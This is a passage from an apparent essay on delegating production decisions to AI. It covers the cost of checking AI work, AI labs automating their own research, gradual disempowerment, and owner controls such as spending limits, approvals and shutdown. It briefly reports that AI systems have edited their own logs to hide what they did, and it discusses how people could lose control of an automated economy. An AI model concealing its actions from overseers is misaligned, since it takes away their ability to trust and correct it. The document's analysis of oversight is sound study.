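| $500 | All | $5 | No |
| $5,000 | 30% | $15 | No |

In the last case the errors are as expensive as in the first, but the reviewers miss most of them. This could easily happen with higher-level decisions. A reviewer can spot a mistaken order for 3,000 gloves in a few seconds, but $20 of a reviewer's time isn't enough to judge whether a bakery should stop making rye bread.

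Better AI also weakens the case for review. Suppose each error costs the firm $5,000 and perfect review costs $20 per decision. If the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, review prevents an average loss of only $15 per decision, so the firm saves money by dropping it. But if the firm also goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 10,000, about 30 errors get through each week where none did before, even though the AI is more reliable.

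The average can hide two problems. First, the errors may not be independent. Thirty separate mistakes in a week are a nuisance, but the same mistake in every branch on the same day could close the company. Second, the firm may not pay for all the damage. If a $5,000 error costs the firm $1,000 and its customers or neighbours $4,000, a perfect review at the original error rate saves the firm only $10. The firm will stop reviewing, even though reviewing would still be worthwhile for everyone taken together.

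However, a firm that can identify its riskiest decisions can check only those. Suppose 1 per cent of all its decisions are wrong, and the riskiest tenth contain eight out of every ten errors. The error rate in that tenth is then 8 per cent, so a review that catches every error prevents an average loss of $40 per decision reviewed, even when an error costs only $500. The premise about checking is strongest where nobody can tell in advance which decisions are risky.

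### A race between two costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem across the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. The paper compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that the AI did it properly. Computing power and accumulated knowledge rapidly reduce the cost of automating. The cost of verifying falls more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long results take to appear.

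They call the distance between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen. The two costs divide work into four zones. The bakery examples here are illustrations of the zones:

| Zone | Automating | Verifying | In a bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Ordering flour |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Choosing products for the next ten years |
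| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | Decorating a wedding cake |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Earning the neighbours' trust |

This helps explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can check the results in seconds. It also suggests that AI-set production goals will often fall into the runaway-risk zone, because an agent can write a ten-year plan in minutes, but the owner may need most of the ten years to learn whether it was good.

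In that zone, a firm can gain by using unverified AI. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the deal, and Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality. The AI uses real resources to produce output that scores well on the firm's measures but isn't what people wanted. If enough firms do this, they create a "hollow economy", in which recorded output soars while its real value to people collapses. Mona's café was a very small example, because its waste figures were excellent but it had no food.

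The supply of people who can check an AI's work may also shrink. Experts usually learn by doing routine work first, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also stops training its future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Senior staff may speed up the decline by recording what they know as training data for the systems that replace them. Using a second AI as the reviewer gives false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots, as Anthropic found when it put one Claude agent in charge of another in Project Vend.

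Catalini and colleagues don't think a hollow economy is inevitable, and identify three things that could prevent it. Better tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly, which would lower the cost of each review. Trainees could practise on AI simulations to replace the experience they no longer get from junior jobs. And developers could build agents that become cautious when supervision fails. If nobody had reviewed its plans for a month, such a purchasing agent might repeat last week's order instead of trying a new strategy.

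The model depends heavily on verification staying expensive, but in some fields it hasn't. A proof-checking program can confirm each step of an AI's mathematical proof if the proof is in a suitable form, and the program doesn't share the AI's blind spots. People then only have to check that the theorem is the one they care about. No similar check exists for the decision to stop making rye bread, and it is hard to see what one would look like. The model therefore seems most convincing for decisions about what is worth producing, which are the ones that matter most here.

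### AI laboratories as a test case

If competition pushes firms to delegate target-setting to AI, AI laboratories should be among the first to do it. They have the best systems, their work is mostly digital, and each fears falling behind the others. They also know more than most firms about how AI goes wrong, so if they delegate a great deal, ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the reason.

AI companies' plans fit the argument well. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI models for its own coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Piper expects people's role to shrink to reading AI-written reports about other AI systems, with each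 new report arriving before anyone has finished the last. The companies hope to run more AI researchers than people have the attention to supervise.

The premise about checking also applies to research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the worry that each faster round of development leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps build the next one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

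The best outside evidence on what the laboratories do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

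Delegation seems to have given Anthropic a real advantage, though its size is uncertain. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Speeding up one person's work also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

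People still run the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the gain comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The laboratories have handed over much of the research process and some of the decisions about how to reach a goal, but much less of the choice of what to research.

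### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Tests of AI researchers show a similar division. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing counted as twice as efficient.

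Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while final scores had doubled about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration. The premise that AI has an advantage over people is therefore already true for designing experiments on these tasks, although people chose every problem before the model started.

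AI does worse when it has to find its own approach to a question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas, then dropped them because of poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but such bias would not as easily explain the abandoned aims and unspent money. GPT-6.2 Astra was similarly pessimistic when it ran a business.

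Choosing between research proposals is even closer to setting a production goal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The paper estimated that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

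*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what scientists published in 2026. The AI proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the experts could also score badly. They are still reasonable evidence that AI is not yet as good at choosing what to work on as it is at doing the work.

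A firm might delegate these choices anyway if AI judgement is cheap enough. Suppose, generously, that agreeing with the experts means being right, and that picking the better of two projects is worth an extra $1,000. A human judge who is right 77 per cent of the time is then worth $170 more per choice than an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time. The firm should pay for the human if her extra cost is less than that. If the better project is worth only an extra $100, she is worth $17 more, and the firm may well let the AI choose. On this reasoning, people would lose the small choices first, even if AI never improved.

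### A call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR was examining Anthropic's acceleration at the time. The premise about competition would lead us to expect a company to speed up even while its head asks everyone to slow down.

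Companies can slow down more easily together than alone, because none falls behind if they all do it. But each would gain by quietly breaking an agreement to slow down, and outsiders would struggle to notice. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speed of its research, and the estimate is still very uncertain.

Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI help lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. The company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and METR's estimate for October puts Anthropic close to it, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic could keep both promises while delegating more and more of its research to AI.

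A laboratory could also take small steps alone, such as examining each new model for two weeks before using it for research. It could keep using the old model in the meantime. A leading laboratory could accept this delay more easily than one that is trying to catch up. If a laboratory took back decisions from AI for a year and kept its customers and investors, that would be strong evidence against the premise about competition.

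### Slow companies and wary customers

Critics of the delegation argument think most firms will change far more slowly than AI laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

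This objection is mainly to the premise about competition. A bakery that keeps its human manager is in no danger from a rival that will take five years to decide whether to replace its own. Firms with loyal customers, a good location or little competition can stay inefficient for even longer. But the objection is about timing, and it is weaker for new firms, because a start-up that has never had human managers has nothing to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as a starting point for analysis and want to remove some of them, so they are not predicting that firms will stay as they are.

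Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This counts against escalation, because an AI that is excellent at scheduling ovens may never be as good at deciding what a bakery is for. The research tests support them for now. But TasteVal's tasks were also open-ended, at least in how the model could approach them, and AI beat the experts. The chasm might instead be between problems that someone has already framed and those that no one has. If so, AI could move far up the hierarchy of decisions before reaching the chasm, because an owner who asks for a profit has already framed the problem quite well.

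Customers' distrust also works against the premise about competition by making delegation expensive. Suppose a bakery chain saves $30,000 a year by replacing a manager with an AI, but loses $40,000 in profit because customers who dislike the idea buy $100,000 less. The chain is $10,000 worse off and will probably rehire the manager. This depends on customers knowing about the AI. They can see that a shop has no staff, but not that an AI decided how many loaves to bake. Distrust is also likely to be weaker further up the supply chain. A battery maker's customers, for example, are other companies that care mostly about price and quality.

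The premise about checking depends partly on liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes. In the earlier example, a firm that paid only $1,000 of a $5,000 loss had no reason to buy a $20 review. If a court makes it pay the full $5,000, a review that catches every error saves it $50 on average, so checking becomes profitable again. Its rivals face the same rule, so it doesn't fall behind by checking. Catalini and colleagues favour liability for this reason, and expect firms to compete partly on their ability to insure what their AI does.

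However, liability doesn't make an ineffective review worthwhile. If reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the errors, they still save just $15, and a firm that has to pay for every error will do better to avoid the decision, buy insurance or find a better way of checking. Courts also need someone who can show harm. In Critch's story, nobody can make a case against the automated companies because they sell people so many cheap goods.

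### Whether AI has to replace people at all

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) dispute the argument's assumption that better AI naturally means AI that works without people. They think AI, like any technology, can develop in several directions, and that researchers have put too much effort into full automation, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. If the most profitable AI were the kind that made good managers better, a firm could keep up with its rivals without replacing its managers. The premise about competition would still be true, but competition would favour teams of people and AI.

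Most AI systems are black boxes, which users judge only by the final result. Unger and Narayanan also propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties along the way so that users could check them. They ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produced only finished programs and no readable code. Programmers couldn't inspect or correct the work, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them. Unger and Narayanan think many other occupations are heading for a similar situation, because AI developers have few records of how people in those jobs get from a question to an answer.

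If a white-box agent cut the price of a review from $20 to $4, a review that caught every error would be worth buying even if an error cost only $500, as would a review that caught 30 per cent of errors costing $5,000 each. The owner could then afford to find out why her AI proposed to stop making rye bread. The explanation would help her only if it were true, and Piper reports that AI systems have sometimes edited their own logs to conceal what they did.

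Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are moving towards collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. This gives their view some support, but those businesses might try automation again when a better model comes out. AI companies are already collecting detailed records of how people do their jobs, mostly to automate those jobs. The same records could train agents that show their work, if enough customers were willing to pay for them.

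## How people could lose control of an automated economy

If delegation spreads until AI systems set most of an economy's production goals, people could lose control of the economy even if every owner could still change the systems' instructions and every citizen could still vote. They would have lost control if they could no longer set goals for the economy and reliably achieve them.

### What control takes

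Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control, drawn largely from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. A person or group in control can set goals and change them later. It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the people or systems working for it have goals that fit its own.

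In a country where AI-run firms grow the wheat, mill it and bake the bread, voters might want affordable bread in every town. They couldn't set that goal if their parliament were deadlocked, but a more likely problem is that they couldn't change a goal once it was in place. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who loses a whole holiday by refusing to leave a blocked road to the airport. The country could get stuck in a similar way if its mills signed ten-year contracts with frozen-dough factories before anyone asked whether people liked frozen dough.

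The loop can fail at any of its three steps. A bus company might cut routes based only on data from its timetable app, overlooking older passengers who don't use it. A food ministry that collects bread prices four times a year will have badly outdated data if AI-run bakeries change their products every week. Officials also need an accurate model of the economy to make good decisions, and AI systems would keep redesigning that economy.

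The third condition, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety", is that a controller has enough capacity to handle the range of problems it faces. An office that can handle one complaint may be unable to handle a thousand. Capacity also doesn't help if nobody uses it. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours. Similarly, a ministry might have the legal power to overrule any bakery but only enough staff to overrule three a month.

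The fourth condition can fail even if every firm does what its owner wants. Chin and colleagues describe two managers at one company, one dismissing staff to cut costs while the other hires staff to raise output. In the bread example, a milling agent might sell flour to the highest bidder while a bakery agent closes its least profitable shops. Some towns would then have no bread, even though both agents were following sensible instructions.

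In all of these cases, people lose control without any AI gaining it. The bidding programs that ran up the price of the fly genetics book gained no control, for example, but nobody could sell the book. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can take control away from people through disruption alone, well before it reaches superhuman ability. Monitoring only for AI that disobeys orders would miss this kind of loss.

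People can lose control of an economy at one level without losing it at a higher one. A country could lose any say over which mill supplies which bakery and still get its bread. But enough such losses together could end its control at the higher level too, and it is hard to know in advance how many that would take.

### Why economies have mostly served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole civilisation could lose control this way, a little at a time. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

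1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.
3. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people, which also weakens their deliberate influence.
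4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because influence over one can buy influence over the others.
6. People could therefore become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The first two steps describe the present fairly well. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent for over a century. Most of the economy is people making things for other people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, and she has the money because somebody else wants her work.

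The third step is the most important part of the argument. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers. A boycott works if the seller needs the boycotters' money, which most people earn by working. Even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on ordinary people may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

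That also makes the claim hard to test. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues observe that such governments can keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by handing out money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have been fairly generous while giving citizens little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' work won't necessarily neglect them, but they have less to bargain with if it does.

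The fifth step concerns the proposal that governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues say this would only move the burden. Citizens would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies would also have good reason to spend their wealth on politics, as tobacco firms did for decades.

Most of these steps describe people's influence weakening, but the conclusion is that they would lose it. A union that can halve a factory's output has less power than one that can shut the factory down, but it still has plenty. How much influence people would keep depends on what happens to their wages, spending, property and understanding of the economy.

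### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may become much richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. For example, a family could eat better than before in an economy that mostly produced computers for use by other computers. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, housing or energy, even though the economy as a whole is enormously productive.

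Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because GDP and living standards would both be rising. Some people might not mind it, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it a great loss because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources toward goals it chose.

Neither outcome would necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A country whose parliament still met but could no longer change anything would meet the first condition. If parliament could rebuild its influence over twenty years, the loss would be serious but not permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to expect influence to be hard to recover, but doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

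### Wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to pay once AI can do every kind of valuable work. Its two main assumptions are that some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", is enough to do any job a person can do, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and live performance, doesn't need to. In his model, AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

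In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute she saves. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because the compute that could replace her has other uses.

Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each one would take 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5. Each worker then earns $50, no matter how much compute there is.

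| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1% |

The last column also shows how much output would be lost if all the workers went on strike. Their pay is the same in every row, but a strike would halve output in the first row and barely reduce it in the third. Restrepo's title refers to this difference. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would miss us in a world with AGI.

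Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would make as much there as they used to, so an efficient market couldn't pay them less on average outside the zone. But the proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, it must compete with the AI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. He expects AI to help by expanding the supply of energy and usable land, but it might not do so fast enough.

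The result is also about workers as a group. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better software, pay in a trade drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only workers in that trade could do. A baker might earn more each year for a decade and then lose half her income in a month.

The model describes a limit that the economy may be far from reaching. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁶ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. Total computing power has grown since those estimates, and software may need far less of it than a brain to do the same job, so wages could lose their importance much sooner than this comparison suggests.

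### Spending

People who have money can still influence production through what they buy. McAllester's plan for a fully automated economy relies on this influence, since it takes its weights from consumers' purchases. The influence becomes less direct if AI agents do the shopping.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded on behalf of 69 of the company's staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals with one another without asking their owners for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the staff then exchanged the actual goods.

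People were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent predicted his taste very well but had no information about what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in parallel, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

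People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They had seen the results of all four markets side by side, which is more than an ordinary shopper would see.

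In this market, which model someone had mattered more than the instructions they gave it. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on their chance of a sale or on the price, after accounting for these sellers' higher initial asking prices.

In control-loop terms, the agents acted fairly well, but their owners were poor at sensing the results. An owner who doesn't know that she is getting bad deals has no reason to change her agent. Still, this was a small, friendly market among volunteers at an AI company, and few people would study a $12 purchase closely. Many people overpay at flea markets without finding out. A family whose agent overpaid for food every week might notice eventually, especially if it could compare bills with the neighbours.

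The effect on production could be larger than the effect on any one shopper. Anthropic warns that sellers may start competing for the attention of AI agents instead of people. A bakery might then do better by rewriting its product descriptions than by improving its bread. The agents might also become customers. One employee told her agent to buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Purchases like that would distort McAllester's plan only if agents had much larger budgets.

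### Ownership

If wages shrink as a share of income, people could live on what they own. In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of compute, who could all be human.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers what could happen if people do not control AI systems. The systems might gain the legal right to make agreements, work through human "puppets" or operate illegally. Even if they respected everyone's property, the human and AI economies could exist side by side, each building up its own capital, and the human economy would become a vanishingly small share of the total.

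Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own the rest. If people's capital grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-owned capital grows by 20 per cent, then after 30 years people have 2.4 times as much as they started with, but only about half of the total. After 60 years they have nearly six times as much as they started with, but only about 1 per cent of the total, even though nobody has taken any capital from them.

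This is relative disempowerment, but it can become absolute for anything in fixed supply. If demand from data centres and solar farms raised the price of land tenfold in those first 30 years, people's capital would buy about a quarter as much land as before. They could protect themselves by owning land and not selling it.

The arithmetic applies only if AI systems own part of the economy. If people own every AI company, their combined share stays at 100 per cent, and what matters is which people own them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that owning the old kind of capital may not be enough to keep power, but it doesn't show that people who own the new kind would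 lose it.

### Understanding

To keep control of the economy, owners also have to understand what they own. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine, yet end up with nothing to consume.

In one model, a machine's software determines how it divides its output between new machines and goods for people. Each machine lasts for one round of production, so an efficient one makes exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Each machine also copies its software onto every machine it makes. If a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 replacements, and nothing stops it, its descendants become 1 per cent more numerous every round, and each of them makes slightly less for people than an efficient machine does.

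The market can stop this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. The price of the faulty machines can then fall to zero, so firms have no reason to give them much electricity, and they die out. But if buyers have only a slightly inaccurate reading of how many new machines each seller's machine produced, they can identify a faulty machine only when its reading is higher than any reading an efficient machine could have.

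To be as hard on the faulty machine as possible, assume that the market scraps all its offspring whenever this happens. The average number of surviving copies is then

copies made × chance of escaping notice

Suppose the readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. The highest reading an efficient machine can produce is then 1.1.

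| Copies made | Chance of escaping notice | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |

Machines with a slight bias toward producing more machines spread, even though those with a stronger bias die out. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because any imperfect measurement will miss a small enough bias. Ely and Szentes prove that the only market outcome safe from such errors is one in which machines make only machines.

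This is consistent with the earlier point that a closed loop of companies serving no consumers would make a loss. A fault in a machine can't lower the price buyers will pay if they can't see it.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that machines pass on their own software, along with any errors in it. A real manufacturer can catch even the smallest change by installing software from a master copy and checking that the two match exactly. But Ely and Szentes mean copying in a loose sense that includes cases such as AI systems helping to train new ones. Errors could more plausibly spread that way, because there may be no master copy to check against.

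People in the model also can't rewrite the software or produce anything without the machines, and nobody acts on the overall trend. In practice, someone would investigate if the supply of bread fell for ten years in a row. The proof shows that the efficient outcome is unstable, but it doesn't establish how long the decline would take, and a slow decline would give people time to respond.

The result also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would have a 5 per cent chance of being detected. If the market scrapped every machine it detected, each faulty machine would leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average, so this fault would die out. The model is best read as a warning that owning machines and being able to unplug them may not be enough to keep control, rather than as a forecast of what a market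 would do.

### Owners, voters and honest agents

An automated economy seems unlikely to produce goods that benefit no one as long as people own the companies, because owners want something for their money. This is a good answer to Scott Alexander's story of batteries that serve only other machines, but it doesn't protect people who own very little. If 1% of the population received nearly all the income, a production plan that weighted people by how much they buy would mostly serve that 1%.

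*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the disempowerment argument by pointing out that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a fair point, and governments have often overruled markets. But people would then depend heavily on the state just as it came to need them less, so votes probably offer more protection if people use them early.

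Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could drift away from what people want even if every AI did exactly what its instructions said. Well-behaved AI agents might not warn us that this was happening. The bakery's agent could truthfully report that closing a shop would raise profits, but no one would have asked it about bread in the country as a whole.

If asked, an honest AI that knew the economy well could warn a government that several towns were about to lose their last bakery, probably sooner than any official would. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself suggests developing AI delegates to speak for people's interests. Good agents could therefore restore much of people's ability to notice problems in the economy. They would do less to help people act on those problems, because an owner who learns that her whole industry is heading for trouble still loses money if she is the only one to change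 course. People would also need agents as capable as the other side's, and Project Deal suggests they might not notice if theirs were weaker.

### Markets that nobody steers

Some critics say people can't lose control of the economy because they never had it. Nobody decides the world price of wheat, for example. Chin and colleagues agree that absolute control is impossible, but they don't think control requires it. In most rich countries, governments can make sure that people have bread without deciding who bakes it.

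The objection sensibly compares human control of an automated economy with the partial control people have now, rather than with an ideal in which they direct everything. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because although nobody steers today's markets, the people in them correct some mistakes. Workers resign or refuse orders, customers complain, and managers sometimes ignore a bad instruction. In the San Francisco gift shop, a clerk ignored requests that made no sense on the shop floor. Nobody designed these corrections as a system, and they could disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

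Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people organise, strike, vote and fight over new technology. They also act on their expectations. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over the economy may revolt long before it could.

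This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, since conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and resist, but mostly to explain why they might fail. Jedlička's examples are historical analogies, and he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. To preserve human control, resistance would also need leverage, so it would have to come while the economy still depended on human labour. A general strike over automation could be devastating while wages were half of output, but nearly useless once they were 1 per cent.

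### Signs that control is weakening

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how complicated laws become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

These figures would be useful, but several of them measure how much AI does, which isn't the same as how little people control. An AI could make every decision in a bakery and still follow its owner's wishes closely. A fall in labour's share of income is ambiguous too, because people might be living comfortably on dividends from companies they fully control. The four conditions suggest more direct signs:

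| Condition | What weakening control might look like |
|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A government or an owner changes a goal, and production carries on as before |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | People learn of important changes later each year, often from the harm they cause |
| Enough capacity | Taking a decision back from AI costs more each year, or takes longer |
| Goals that fit together | Firms meet their targets while shortages and complaints increase |

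Any of these can have an ordinary cause. Governments failed to meet their goals long before AI, and a bread shortage may just be the result of a bad harvest. A better test would be to change something on purpose. A government could ask for 5 per cent more bread in one region and record how long the firms took to supply it, what it cost and whether anyone could explain the delay. If it repeated the request every few years and the firms kept taking longer, it would have evidence of declining control while it still had enough control to do something about it.

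## Mandates, budgets, approvals and shutdown inside the firm

An owner can't run experiments on a national bread supply, but she can keep a good deal of control over her own firm. Companies have always had to manage staff who know more than their bosses, and they could use many of the same methods on an AI planner. Suppose a bakery chain lets an AI decide what each shop bakes, where the flour comes from and when the ovens run. The owner could keep seven checks:

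| Check | What it mainly governs | What she needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Production goals | What she wants, and what matters most | Circumstances change and the wording no longer fits |
| Limits on spending and quantities | Production goals and route | What normal amounts look like | Small steps add up, or the limits go out of date |
| Approval of large or irreversible steps | Production goals and route | What the step will lead to | She approves without understanding it |
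| Separation of duties | Route | Who or what can carry out each step | The separate parts share a mistake |
| Independent records | Process | What should have happened | Nobody reads them, or they omit what matters |
| Sampled audits | Route and process | What a good decision looks like | Rare errors escape the sample |
| Power to stop | All three | That something is wrong, and what happens after stopping | Stopping costs too much |

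### Setting limits

The mandate might require the planner to make a profit, keep every shop open and never drop the hospital contract. The first requirement is an objective, while the other two rule out certain plans, however profitable.

The miniature economy of bread and chips shows what such a rule can cost. When chips sold at 10, the best plan was 40 batches of chips and no bread, worth 400. If the owner insists on at least 20 batches of bread, the best plan is 20 of bread and 30 of chips, worth 380. The rule costs her 20, and she can set it without understanding the rest of the plan, but she has to know in advance that she wants bread and how much.

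Spending limits are easy to enforce because ordinary software can block a payment. But a limit on each order doesn't limit the total. A planner allowed to spend $500 per order could place 30,000 orders in an hour and spend $15 million without breaking the rule. A weekly cap on total spending would probably have restrained Mona, the Stockholm café's AI manager, more than a per-order cap.

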